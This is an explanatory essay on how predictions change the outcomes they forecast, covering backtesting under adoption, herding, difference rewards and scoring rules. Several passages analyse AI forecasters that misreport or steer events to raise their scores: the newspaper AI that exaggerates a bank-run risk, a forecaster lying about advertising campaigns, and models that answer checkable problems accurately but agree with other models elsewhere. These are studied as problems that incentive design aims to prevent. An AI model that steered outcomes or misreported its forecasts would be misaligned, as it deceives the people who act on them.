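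In one equilibrium, the informed workers report their evidence and the rest guess at random, which is what the program needs. In another, everyone reports the prejudice. A worker who expects the others to report it does best by reporting it too, however much they know, as in Keynes's beauty contest.

Della Penna and Reid give the example of translators who assume that a foreign word means whatever it sounds like. A hundred of them translating German into English would all write "hand" for *Hand*, which is right, and "gift" for *Gift*, which actually means poison. If there were another language in which both translations were correct, a hundred honest experts in it would give the same answers. A program trained on these translations would receive identical labels in the two cases, so it would have to treat both groups as reliable or both as unreliable, and it would be wrong about one of them.

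The argument depends only on the reports being identical, so changing the scoring rule doesn't avoid it. It applies to both peer prediction and the *Bayesian truth serum*. The latter, a 2004 method, asks people to predict how often others will give each answer and rewards answers that prove more common than predicted. If the translators and the experts also make the same predictions, their records are still identical. Such rules can make honesty an equilibrium, but they can't be used to determine afterwards whether people reached that equilibrium or another.

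A few known answers are enough to remove the problem. Someone who knows that *Gift* means poison can identify the workers who are judging words by their sound. The program can then judge other workers by how often they agree with those already identified, provided that enough of them have labelled the same words. It can also start from information about the prejudice itself. The 170 or so known answers that Shafayat and colleagues used to decide when to stop training served a similar purpose.

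This remedy assumes that workers behave the same way whether or not someone knows the answer. That is harder to ensure when models work on problems beyond human expertise, because the problems with known answers will mostly be easier ones. A model could learn to answer those accurately and agree with the other models on the rest.

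## Can past data show how a model will perform once others use it too?

Testing a model on past data is reliable only if the model will later be used under the same conditions. A developer can test a trading model on old prices, but those prices come from a time when nobody traded on the model's forecasts. *Algometrics* (Schmitt, 2026) proves that such a test can provide no information about how the model will perform in use, however long the price record is.

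Schmitt defines *historical risk* as a forecaster's average error on outcomes that its forecasts didn't affect, and *deployment risk* as its average error once people act on the forecasts and change the outcomes. Deployment risk is the deployed loss of performative prediction with adoption added as a variable. Adoption is the share of traders or capital that follows the forecaster.

### Every strength of feedback fits the same record

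The first of Schmitt's theorems needs only a one-line model:

Y = μ(H) + βA + noise.

Y is the outcome, H is everything known beforehand, and μ(H) is the average outcome given H if nobody acts on the forecast. A is the action the forecast leads to, such as a purchase, and β is the effect of one unit of A on Y. In the old data A is always zero, so βA is also zero and every value of β fits equally well.

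Suppose a signal of 2 has always preceded a price rise of 2%, and traders who adopt the forecast will buy 2 units when they see it. Let β be the change in that rise, in percentage points, for each unit they buy. If β is 0, the price will still rise by 2%. If β is −0.5, it will rise by 1%, and if β is −1, it won't move. More data from before the traders adopted the forecast would not show which value is right, because it would not include the effect of their buying.

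Traders know a good deal about how orders in general move prices, so they can still learn about β from other sources, such as an existing estimate of Kyle's λ. But that estimate has to come from records of orders, because a longer history without any orders based on the forecast contains no information about β.

Schmitt compares this to the *reflection problem*, which the economist Charles Manski described in 1993. It is the difficulty of telling whether individuals follow their group or merely resemble it. Suppose each fund buys

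J × (average purchases of all funds) + s × (news) + its own random amount.

J measures how much funds copy one another, and s measures how strongly each responds to the news. The random amounts cancel in the average, so average purchases are s/(1 − J) times the news. If funds buy 2 units on average for each unit of good news, s could be 2 with no copying, or s could be 1 with J at 0.5. Each fund's record would look the same in both cases, even though copying accounts for half of all purchases in the second.

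### The best model can become the worse one

Feedback would matter less if it raised every model's error equally, because a developer could still pick the model with the best record. Schmitt's second theorem rules this out. On past data the outcome is H plus noise, where H is now a single signal with mean 0 and variance 1. One forecaster predicts H in full, and a cautious one predicts a quarter of H. Once a share α of the market trades on a forecast of cH, the outcome becomes

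H − γαcH + noise,

where γ is the strength of the crowding. Leaving out the noise, which adds the same amount to every figure, the average squared error is (c(1 + γα) − 1)². Schmitt sets γ to 1.35, which gives the following errors.

| Share of the market that adopts the forecaster | Full forecaster | Cautious forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.56 |
| 25% | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 44% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
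| 100% | 1.82 | 0.17 |

At full adoption, a signal of 1 leads the full forecaster to predict 1, but the resulting trades push the outcome down by 1.35, to −0.35. The cautious forecaster predicts 0.25, and its smaller trades leave the outcome at 0.66. The cautious forecaster becomes the more accurate of the two once adoption passes about 44%, where γα is 0.6.

Each column describes a different market, because each forecaster is judged on the outcomes that its own use produces. This is the right comparison for a regulator or a company that supplies the whole market, but a single trader faces a different choice. If everyone else uses the cautious forecaster, the outcome is 0.66H, and a lone trader who predicts H has a squared error of 0.11, against 0.17 for the others. Traders who care about their own accuracy therefore have a reason to drop the forecaster that works better when everyone uses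 it, much as the ten funds in the crowding game took positions that were too large.

If everyone used the model, a forecast of about 0.43H would be correct. Repeatedly retraining on the latest data wouldn't reach that forecast, because the feedback is so strong that each round overshoots by more than the last.

Caution helps here only because the feedback is negative. If trading on a forecast instead pushed the outcome towards it by half the forecast, a forecaster that predicted 2H would be exactly right at full adoption, even though its forecasts were too large on past data. The cautious forecaster would be the worst of the three.

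### Do published signals fade because people use them?

Schmitt cites the decay of published stock-market anomalies as a real case of the same mechanism. An anomaly is a characteristic of companies, such as a low price relative to book value, that has predicted higher or lower share returns than standard theory allows. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 anomalies. For each, they simulated buying the 20% of shares with the highest predicted returns and betting against the 20% with the lowest. The average monthly return was 0.582% in the period the original studies covered, 0.402% between the end of that period and publication, and 0.264% after publication.

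Studies of patterns in share returns were published an average of 56 months after their data ended, and this gap helps to separate two reasons why a pattern's returns might fall. Researchers who try many patterns will publish some that worked by luck, and these should fade as soon as the original data end. Traders who learn of a pattern from the journal can erode it only after publication. McLean and Pontiff estimate that returns were 26% lower than in the original data during the gap and 58% lower after publication, and they attribute at least the difference, 32 percentage points, to traders. After publication, trading in the relevant shares rose, as did short selling of those predicted to do badly. A pattern's returns also began to move more closely with those of patterns already published, as they would if the same investors were now trading them all.

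Later work attributes more of the decline to luck. Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, found that the Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) of published strategies fell by 43% after publication. Signs of overfitting, such as a complicated formula or results that depended on a few observations, predicted which strategies would fall most. Measures of how easily traders could exploit a strategy added almost no predictive power. The best single predictor was the year of publication, which fits both overfitting and exploitation by traders, since later researchers had searched the data harder and later traders reacted faster.

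*Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) compares published predictors of stock returns with predictors found by searching 29,000 accounting ratios without any theory. After the original sample periods, the published predictors kept 53% of their returns and the unpublished ratios kept 51%. If publication were the main cause of decay, the unpublished ratios should have kept more of their returns than the published predictors did. But many of them captured the same themes as published research, so traders acting on the published versions would have reduced the returns on the unpublished ones too.

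Commercial products show a similar decline. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) compares the marketed track records of 1,726 investment strategies with their live results, using data from the asset manager that employs Liu. At a common level of risk, annual returns were 2.1 to 3.1 percentage points lower in live use. Strategies launched after an unusually good run for their type did worst, while the number of similar strategies launched around the same time did not predict the average decline. Providers apparently launch the types of strategy that have just done well by luck, and the good returns then do not continue.

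None of this shows a reversal in ranking like the one in Schmitt's example. McLean and Pontiff's anomalies still earned money on average after publication. Their evidence on trading makes it likely that use caused some of the decay, but how much is uncertain.

The evidence on language models is thinner. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) had GPT-4 classify overnight headlines about American companies. They simulated buying shares with good news and betting against those with bad news when the market opened, then closing both positions at the end of the day. Before trading costs, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021, 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. They see the decline as suggestive evidence that wider use of language models made prices react to news sooner.

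The timing fits that explanation less well than it seems, because most of the first and largest drop came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. However, Lopez-Lira and Tang cite evidence that hedge funds were starting to use generative AI that year. Chance could also explain the first drop, since a Sharpe ratio from a single quarter has a standard error of about 2.

*Trading with the Devil* (2025) reports a steady decline from early 2023 to early 2025 in signals from TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting model, and interprets this as the market absorbing them. But the decline did not speed up when the developers released either version of the model, and a slow change in market conditions would produce the same pattern. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) lists several other possible causes of this kind, including changes in volatility and trading costs. An earlier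 version of that paper interpreted unexplained decay as crowding.

### Acting at random to measure the effect

Schmitt's third theorem, however, shows that ordinary least squares can estimate β if somebody varies the action at random. For example, a fund could toss a coin each day, buying one unit on heads and selling one on tails. Nothing else differs systematically between the two kinds of day, so half the difference in average outcomes estimates the effect of one unit.

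With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated coefficients is at most

(σL/λ)√(2p ln(2p/δ)/n).

Here n is the number of observations, p the number of inputs including the action, σ the size of the noise, L the largest size the inputs can take together, and λ a measure of how much they vary independently of one another. Suppose there are two unrelated inputs, the signal and the action, each equal to 1 half the time and −1 the other half, and σ is 0.5. With 10,000 observations, the error is at most 0.03 with 95% probability. The typical error is much smaller, about 0.005, because the formula gives an upper bound. Both errors halve when the number of observations quadruples.

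The theorem assumes that the effect is linear and shows up within a short, fixed time, and that the noise averages zero whatever happened before. Real price impact grows more like the square root of the order size, as Schmitt acknowledges. If an order for one unit moves the price by 1 cent, an order for 100 units would move it by a dollar under a linear rule, but by only 10 cents under the square-root rule. A fund that experimented only with small orders and assumed a linear effect would badly overestimate the effect of large ones.

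A fund also can't learn from its own random orders how many others will adopt the same model or how rivals will respond. Measuring that directly would require varying adoption, for example by releasing a model to all the traders in some markets and none in others, as the music experiment did by showing download counts in separate worlds. Where this isn't possible, Schmitt suggests that developers at least report a *crowding curve*, which plots performance against assumed adoption. The table above gives such values for two forecasters.

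Even a trial on real users can be misleading if those users react differently from the people who come later. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) derive limits on how wrong such a trial can be. In the worst case, an app's existing users make its predictions come true while the wider population makes them false.

A simpler experiment tests whether predictions have any effect at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning yes-or-no predictions at random before training a model, then comparing outcomes in the two groups. If p₀ and p₁ are the chances of the outcome under each prediction, the number of cases they require in each group is

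N = 3.84 × (2s − s²)/(2d²),

where s is p₀ + p₁ and d is the difference between them. Suppose an online course tells random students that they will finish or that they will drop out, and 55% of the first group finish compared with 50% of the second. Detecting this takes about 770 students per group. If the difference were one percentage point, it would take about 19,000.

At these sample sizes, the expected difference only just reaches statistical significance, so the test would miss a real effect of that size about half the time. Detecting it four times in five takes roughly twice as many cases. Because the test compares averages, it could also find nothing if a prediction encouraged some students and discouraged as many others. In some settings, random predictions can't be used at all. For example, no hospital would tell doctors at random that a patient is going to die.

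### Learning from predictions already made

Some companies could learn about feedback from their own records, without running an experiment, if those records included their models' predictions. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) train a second model to forecast the outcome from a person's features x and the first model's prediction ŷ. They then change ŷ in the second model's input to estimate what would happen under a different prediction.

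This fails if the old predictions were an exact function of the features. Suppose the true outcome is x + 0.5ŷ, where x is a feature and ŷ is the prediction, and the old model always predicted ŷ = 2x. Every recorded outcome is then 2x. The records fit the true rule, but they fit two other rules equally well, one in which the outcome is 2x whatever the prediction and one in which the outcome equals the prediction. If a new model predicted 0 for everyone, the outcome would be x, but the other two rules imply 2x and 0. The difficulty is much the same as Manski's, because the two possible causes, the feature and the prediction, never vary separately.

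Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the records are enough:

- **Random variation.** The old model added some noise to its predictions, perhaps to protect privacy. People with the same features then received different predictions.
- **A more complicated prediction.** The old model predicted x², say, while the direct effect of x on the outcome is known to be a straight line. Any curve in the outcomes must then come from the predictions.
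- **A cutoff.** The old model gave only a few possible answers, such as "high risk" and "low risk". People just above and just below the line are nearly identical, so a jump in outcomes there reveals the effect of the label.

The last two also require the effects of features and predictions to add without interacting. In tests that combined real census data with simulated outcomes, the second model recovered the effect in all three situations, and a little noise in the predictions was enough to recover it. When the old predictions were completely determined by the features, including them as an input made the forecasts worse.

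The method assumes that one person's prediction doesn't affect another person's outcome. That may be reasonable for bank loans, but it fails for a crowded trade, where each trader's forecast changes everybody's return.

Records also need to include what people did in response to recommendations. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026), on how often AI search tools cite a website, proves that a record of situations, recommendations and outcomes cannot be used to identify an action's effect if it omits the action. In simulations, an analysis without the actions never detected an effect of 20 percentage points, while an analysis that included which cases had received the action always did.

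### When the past is a good guide

Past data are enough if the model's footprint is small. Schmitt proves that the feedback gap is at most the average effect of the model's actions over all situations, times the sensitivity of the loss to the outcome. The effect of each action is its size times the effect per unit of action. If a fund measures its error in percentage points and its trades never move a return by more than 0.001 points, the gap is at most 0.001. The complexity of the model makes no difference. A one-line rule that controls a tenth of the market has a larger footprint than a huge neural network that trades a few shares.

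An estimate of the model's effect on returns has to count everyone who uses it. If a thousand funds of that size make the same trade and their effects add up, returns could move by a percentage point.

Past data can show how a new model will perform if the model's influence on outcomes will be about the same as its predecessor's, even if that influence is large. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that if each unit of prediction moves the outcome by a, relying on old data adds a squared error of a² times the average squared difference between the new predictions and the old ones. When a is 0.3, predictions that differ from the old ones by 2 units add 0.36, but a difference of 0.1 adds less than 0.001. Data that the old model influenced are therefore a reliable guide to a similar replacement with the same number of users. They can mislead when the predictions or the number of people acting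 on them change a lot.

### What herding statistics can separate

Regulators who want to know whether traders already crowd together often have records of trades but no experiment. The usual measure comes from Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The Impact of Institutional Trading on Stock Prices*, who studied 769 American funds, mostly pension funds, and defined herding as buying or selling the same shares at the same time. For each share, it is

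|b − p| − E,

where b is the fraction of the funds trading that share that bought it, and p is the average of this fraction over all shares. E is the gap between them that chance alone would produce on average.

Suppose ten funds trade a share, eight of them buy, and p is one half. The gap is 0.3. Subtracting 0.123, the average gap for ten independent coin tosses, gives a measure of about 0.18. The funds agreed more than they usually would by chance. But the measure would be the same whether the eight funds copied one another, read the same earnings report or ran the same language model. Cipriani and Guarino's objection to treating every cluster of trades as herding therefore applies here, as does Manski's problem.

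The measure can also miss herding. If 80% of the funds trading each share buy it, p is also 0.8, and the measure averages about zero although most funds are on the same side of the market. *A new measure of herding and empirical evidence* points out that it ignores how much each fund buys. It also depends on how many funds trade each share. If funds lean 60 to 40 towards buying half of the shares and 60 to 40 towards selling the rest, the measure is about 0.02 with ten funds per share and 0.06 with a hundred, although the funds behave the same way in both cases.

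Another approach, from Christie and Huang in 1995, uses only prices. It treats unusually similar returns across shares on days of large price movements as a sign of herding. But interest-rate news can produce the same pattern, including in the returns that Benhamou and colleagues studied.

Records of which agents could see one another's decisions, like those in the live-trading study described earlier, can help isolate copying. In a stronger test, the experimenter would choose at random which groups of agents see one another's orders. The experimenter would have to fix the prices shown to the other groups in advance, because a price that moved with every order would reveal much of the hidden information.

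## Which reward rules make herding or manipulation less profitable?

Experiments can show how strongly a reward depends on other agents. A designer can also change the reward so that an agent gains less by copying or influencing others.

### Paying each learner for the difference it makes

In 1994 the economist W. Brian Arthur posed a puzzle about El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each person decides separately whether to go, and going is worthwhile only if fewer than 60% of them turn up. If everyone trusts the same forecast, they make it wrong by all going when it predicts a quiet night and all staying home when it predicts a crowd, as with the road that alternately filled and emptied.

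Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, used a version of this puzzle to compare rewards. Every week, each of 168 simulated agents picks one of seven nights. In the simplest case only one night counts, and if y agents choose it, the group earns

7y × exp(−y/6),

where exp(−y/6) is e to the power −y/6. The total rises to 15.45 with six agents and then falls as the bar gets crowded. With all 168 agents it is less than a billionth.

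Suppose six agents have chosen that night and a seventh is deciding whether to join them, which would lower the total by 0.19, to 15.26. If the agents who choose that night split the total equally, the seventh gets 2.18 for joining and nothing for picking another night, so it joins, and so does everyone after it. If every agent receives the whole total, the seventh does better to stay away. But the total also varies with the choices of 167 other agents, so a learner will struggle to notice the drop that its own choice causes.

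A *difference reward* gives each agent the group's total minus what the total would have been without that agent. The seventh agent would get 15.26 − 15.45, or −0.19, for joining. The amount subtracted doesn't depend on the agent's own choice, so a change in that choice that raises its reward raises the group's total by the same amount. The subtraction also removes much of the variation in its reward that other agents cause.

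| Reward | Seventh agent's reward for joining | Weeks to reach the best total, one night counts | Weeks, all nights count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share of the night's total | 2.18 | Never | Never |
| Whole group's total | 15.26 (15.45 for staying away) | 1,250 | 6,500 |
| Difference reward | −0.19 | About 250 | About 200 |

With equal shares, the group's total reward got worse as the agents learned. When all seven nights count equally, the group earns the most if six agents attend on each of six nights and the other 132 all attend on the seventh. Spreading the agents out evenly would earn less than a quarter as much. Under equal shares, any of the 132 would gain by moving to a quieter night, so the best arrangement would not last. Under difference rewards they stay, because moving would lower the group's total and therefore their own reward.

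The overlap charge for crowded funds, described earlier, works the same way, since each fund receives its profit minus the losses it causes the others. In both cases, someone has to decide whose gains and losses to count.

In the bar problem, an agent can calculate its difference reward from the attendance on its own night. Other settings require more knowledge, because the designer has to work out what would have happened without the agent, including how other agents would have acted. Wolpert and Tumer show what can go wrong when some agents follow others. Suppose a leader picks Friday or Saturday and two followers always copy the choice. The group earns 1 if all three go on Friday and 0 if all three go on Saturday. The designer doesn't know that the followers copy the leader, and compares the leader's choice with Saturday while leaving the followers where they were. Suppose also that the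 group's reward formula gives 1.5 when the leader goes on Saturday and the followers go on Friday, which never happens. The leader then gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 for choosing Friday and 0 for Saturday, so it learns to choose Saturday.

In simulations with payoffs chosen to cause this problem, wrong guesses about who followed whom drove the group towards the worst possible result. After 500 weeks, software corrected the guesses by finding, for each agent, the two others whose attendance was most correlated with its own. The group's total then quickly rose to the maximum. This worked because correlated attendance in this simulation came from following, not from a shared reaction to news.

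An approximate difference reward can still be useful. Wolpert and Tumer also simulated routers sending data through a network. Routers that had imperfect information but were rewarded for their estimated effect on total traffic moved more data than routers that always knew the quickest path for their own packets.

### Why an accurate forecaster may prefer a bank run

A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities only if the forecast doesn't change the event. Let p be the forecast and f(p) the event's chance once people have heard it. The average squared error is

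(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

A forecaster that can't affect the event can reduce only the first term, but one that can affect it may accept some error in that term to make the event more predictable, which is a form of steering.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Publishing the forecast changes the chance of a run, and in their formula, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each turn out exactly right. The average squared errors of these forecasts are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. But if the AI announces that a run is certain, the chance of one becomes 94.6% and the average squared error falls to 0.054, the lowest possible. The AI scores best by exaggerating the risk and helping to cause the run, even though a forecast of 10%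 would have been exactly right.

A forecaster with only a little influence over an event can still score better by misreporting. Suppose the self-consistent forecast is 80%, and each extra ten points in the forecast raise the event's chance by two points. Forecasting 80% gives an average squared error of 0.16. Forecasting 90% raises the chance to 82% and lowers the error to 0.154. This is the best-scoring forecast, and it is eight points above the event's actual chance.

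Oesterheld and colleagues prove a limit on such errors. For the squared-error score with two possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast differs from the chance it produces by at most

s × |p − ½|,

where s is the largest change in the chance for each unit of change in the forecast. In the example, s is 0.2 and p is 0.9, so the limit is 0.08, exactly the error found. A forecast near 50% must therefore be nearly honest, while a confident one may not be.

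They also simulated forecasts of events with five possible outcomes, drawing the effect of the forecast at random each time. In the 948 cases that finished, the best-scoring forecast missed the true probabilities by 0.10 on average, about as much as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The simulation doesn't show how often real forecasters would have this much influence, because they made up the effects instead of measuring them.

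### Can a better scoring rule remove the temptation?

Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for events with two possible outcomes, a designer who knows an upper limit on the forecaster's influence can make the error as small as they like. Their rule makes the penalty for a small mistake grow exponentially with the forecast, so the forecaster loses more by misreporting than it can gain by making the event more predictable.

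Limiting the error this way makes accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. With s at 0.2, holding the error to one percentage point requires penalizing a small mistake near two-thirds 28 times as heavily as the same mistake near one-half, and a mistake near 90% about nine million times as heavily as one near 10%. Training with such a rule would give a model almost no incentive to get low probabilities right. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that guarantees such a limit has a similar imbalance. For events with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

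A nearly honest forecaster may still choose which honest forecast to make. Under the exponential rule, the newspaper's AI would prefer a forecast near 90% to one near 10%, because either would come true if made and the higher one earns more reward. Reversing the rule would make it prefer the lower one, but the designer would have to know in advance which outcome is better.

Simply retraining on the latest data also removes the learner's incentive to steer the event, because the learner treats the event's chance as fixed. A prediction market of small traders works in roughly the same way. Depending on where it starts, the newspaper's forecast could still end up at 90%, but not because a run would improve its score.

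This remedy can fail if training indirectly rewards influence. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) points out that a model may learn to search for the forecast with the best expected score, or competition may favour models whose forecasts happen to make events more predictable.

### Scoring only forecasts that nobody sees

Oesterheld and colleagues note that most earlier work on forecasting AIs tried to have them predict situations they couldn't influence. One way is to seal a random share of the forecasts until the outcome is known and score only those. The forecaster then gains nothing by using the unsealed forecasts to influence readers.

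But a forecaster trained on sealed forecasts may be wrong when its forecasts are published, because it learns to predict what happens when nobody sees them. In the festival example from earlier, attendance was 0.2 + 0.6ŷ when the local paper printed a forecast of ŷ. Suppose 30% of the town would come if the paper printed nothing. A forecaster trained on sealed forecasts would predict 30%, but printing that forecast would raise attendance to 38%. Readers could correct for the difference only if they knew how people respond to forecasts.

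Sealing also leaves less training data. If the newspaper seals one forecast in twenty, it needs twenty times as many forecasts to get the same number of scores. In a hospital, sealing a forecast might withhold a warning that would have saved a patient.

### Making forecasters compete

A forecast often changes events because somebody uses it to make a decision. Suppose a company can run one of two advertising campaigns, A with a 50% chance of success or B with a 25% chance. The company asks a forecaster about both, runs the one with the higher forecast, and pays the forecaster according to the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

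If the forecaster is honest, the company runs A and the average score is ln 0.5, or −0.69. If the forecaster claims that A has only a 20% chance, the company runs B, whose result is easier to predict, and the average score rises to −0.56. Nobody discovers the lie because the company never tries A. The example comes from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm, who proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this with a single forecaster if the company always takes the option that looks best.

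Hudson proposes asking at least two forecasters and rewarding each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. Suppose a company uses their forecasts to choose between campaigns, going by the most favourable forecast for each. A more predictable campaign raises every forecaster's score equally, so no forecaster gains by steering the company toward it.

Suppose one forecaster gives A a 20% chance and the other honestly says 50%. The company runs A, and the liar scores −0.92 against the honest forecaster's −0.69, for a reward of −0.22. If both lie, the company runs B and both get zero. Lying together is not stable, because either forecaster could then earn 0.22 by telling the truth about A, which would make the company run A.

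Hudson proves that, in every equilibrium of this game, the company takes its best option and all the forecasters report honestly on that option. Forecasts about the rejected options can still be somewhat wrong. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this result, so developers are unlikely to get it by accident.

Zero-sum scoring also discourages herding around a shared mistake. If two forecasters both give a 70% chance to an event whose true chance is 50%, each gets zero. If one of them switches to 50%, it gets 0.09 on average. A reward for agreeing with the consensus would penalize that correction.

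Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes, where training could exploit a forecast's influence on which action was chosen. With ordinary scoring, the models became very accurate about the actions they steered the decision-maker towards. Their accuracy over all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy over all actions and the decision-maker's results both kept improving. Hudson also retrained models that had already learned to steer. Making two different forecasts from one model compete reduced the steering more and faster than training the model where its forecasts had no effect.

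The proofs assume all the forecasters know the same things. Suppose the rival knows nothing about the campaigns and gives both a 50% chance. Its score is −0.69 whatever happens, so subtracting that score no longer cancels the benefit of a more predictable campaign. Hudson also proves that averaging the two forecasts works when both forecasters are equally informed. But if the company averages them in this case, the informed forecaster can again make it run B by claiming that A has a 20% chance, which raises the forecaster's reward from 0 to 0.13. Using two copies of one model makes equal knowledge more likely, but separate companies' forecasters will often know different things.

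Zero-sum scoring removes the reward for making events predictable to everyone. But a forecaster that can influence events still gains from making them predictable only to itself, and it also has a reason to make its rival's forecast wrong.

### Training a model to predict where arguments lead

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes using two competing models to learn what a person would believe after hearing all the relevant arguments. A predictor forecasts the person's final answer to a question, and an adversary looks for an argument that would move the person as far as possible from that forecast. The predictor updates after each argument, and the process repeats until the forecast stops changing. Developers would then keep the predictor and discard the adversary.

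Suppose the predictor expects the person to settle on a 70% chance that a bridge design is safe. The adversary points out a calculation error, which lowers the person's estimate to 20%, and is rewarded for the 50-point change. If the predictor learns to anticipate such arguments, it will forecast 20% from the start, and the adversary will gain nothing by pointing out the error. In market terms, the predictor is a dealer quoting a price, and the adversary is a trader who profits by moving it.

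A reward for changing minds can encourage misleading arguments. Hubinger hopes that misleading arguments will stop earning rewards, because the adversary can earn its next reward by exposing them. This requires an adversary that optimizes only the reward for its current argument. An adversary that planned ahead might release information in small pieces to collect more rewards. The predictor also needs to ignore the effect of its own forecasts, or it might steer the person towards beliefs that are easy to predict.

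The discussion below the proposal raised several objections:

- **A settled belief may be false.** Some false arguments might stay more convincing than any reply, which Hubinger accepts. An argument could also persuade the person to stop listening, so that no correction ever reaches them.
- **Training may never settle.** Suppose that the question is how many of a thousand coins landed heads, and the person counts half a head for every coin they haven't seen. An adversary can change the estimate by half a head each time it reveals a coin, but earns nothing if the predictor already knows the total. It may therefore do better with a policy that keeps the predictor uncertain. Hubinger replied that an adversary focused only on the current step wouldn't reason this way, but agreed that nobody yet knows how to guarantee such an adversary.
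- **The person has to check too much.** If a person can add only two numbers at a time, checking a sum of a thousand numbers takes about a thousand steps. In a debate between two models, the person can follow the disputed half of the sum each time, which takes about ten steps.
- **Some beliefs take too long to settle.** Someone in 1690 would have needed far more than a few arguments to reach a final view on liberal democracy. A predictor trained on quick questions might answer such a question in an unpredictable way.

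Hubinger answered the third objection by letting the adversary cite the predictor's own answers to smaller sums, so that correct small sums would support correct large ones. But mistaken answers can also support each other. The predictor could defend 2 + 5 = 8 by citing 8 − 5 = 2, and vice versa. For addition, the person can insist that every argument rest on a smaller sum, but many real questions have no obvious smaller version.

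Hubinger's proposal offered arguments about how the two models should behave but no experiment. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models and presents it as a potentially more robust alternative to debate. Its argument also depends on replacing persuasion with an equilibrium of incentives, so, as in the coin example, the incentives help only if training reaches the right equilibrium.

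### Designing the market as well as the traders

Most of these rules change one learner's reward but not the institution around it. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues tested changes to the institution itself in a simulation. Each simulated world had up to 60 prediction-market contracts on whether a dataset would come out within 12 days. A sponsor with a fixed budget paid for a monitor to find news, a market maker to quote prices, and reviewers to decide how each contract should settle. The traders were ten people represented by strong agents, ten represented by weak agents, and ten slow traders acting for themselves.

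Each piece of news led on average to two further reports that only repeated it. When a monitor was paid for every report, it also posted the repeats, and reviewers had to spend time on them. In 40 test worlds, an average of 2.22 contracts were settled wrongly when the sponsor paid per report, compared with 0.80 when it paid only for new evidence. Paying per report did worse in 34 of the worlds.

Rewarding new evidence resembles a difference reward, because it rewards a report only for what it adds to what people already know. This requires someone to recognize repeated evidence, which is easy in a simulation that labels it. Peer prediction is one way to estimate what a report adds when nobody knows the right answer.

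The result is a weak test of the idea because Chen and colleagues built both the monitor's response and the wasted review time into the simulation. They describe the effect as "largely by construction". The benefit to the market was also small. Their overall measure, which adds up improvements in price accuracy and subtracts half a point for each wrongly settled contract, rose only from 2.62 to 2.71. Fewer wrong settlements should have added about 0.7, so the accuracy part must have fallen by about 0.6.

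The simulation also assumed that weak agents would treat repeated reports as independent evidence. Chen and colleagues tested this by having Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 read generated news for six of the worlds. Repeats hardly affected either model's accuracy. Sonnet's average squared error rose from 0.139 to 0.145, and Haiku's fell from 0.151 to 0.150.

Changing the trading rule had a much larger effect. Continuous trading let the agents act before the slow traders, while *batch clearing* fills all the orders in a round together at one price. Batch clearing raised the overall measure from 2.53 to 4.69 and turned the slow traders' average loss of 3.4 into a gain of 9.2. It made no difference when there were no slow traders. With the Claude models' forecasts, batch clearing still improved the overall measure but slightly reduced the slow traders' profits, so whether it protected them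 depended on how the simulated agents behaved.

The advantage of setting the monitoring and review budgets together fell from 3.0 to −0.3 as evidence became more useful for settling contracts. This contradicted an important prediction that Chen and colleagues had registered before running the simulation. They had expected the advantage to be largest when evidence was most useful, because better evidence would reduce the need for review. But reviewers who had prepared for the worst case, with no evidence at all, still benefited from evidence when it arrived, so there was little left to gain from setting the budgets together.

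For other parts of the market, the value of an improvement did depend on which improvements had already been made. Ideal liquidity, which let traders easily act on what they knew, added 0.37 to the overall measure when it came first and nothing when it came last. Better information added 0.09 when it came first and 0.33 when it came last. A designer who tested each change alone would have undervalued information.

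These arguments support testing changes together, but not letting a learner control the whole market. Chen and colleagues would keep existing rules where well-tested agents already achieve the aim under them. They would also prefer fixed rules if a learned rule loses its advantage once people can understand it, anticipate its changes and dispute its decisions. If contributors will share their judgements easily and honestly, combining their forecasts directly may work better than any market. Even in a jointly designed market, Chen and colleagues would keep trading separate from settlement, because an operator that profits from trades and also decides the outcomes could earn more by settling contracts wrongly. They would not list a contract that gave traders a strong reason to cause the event.
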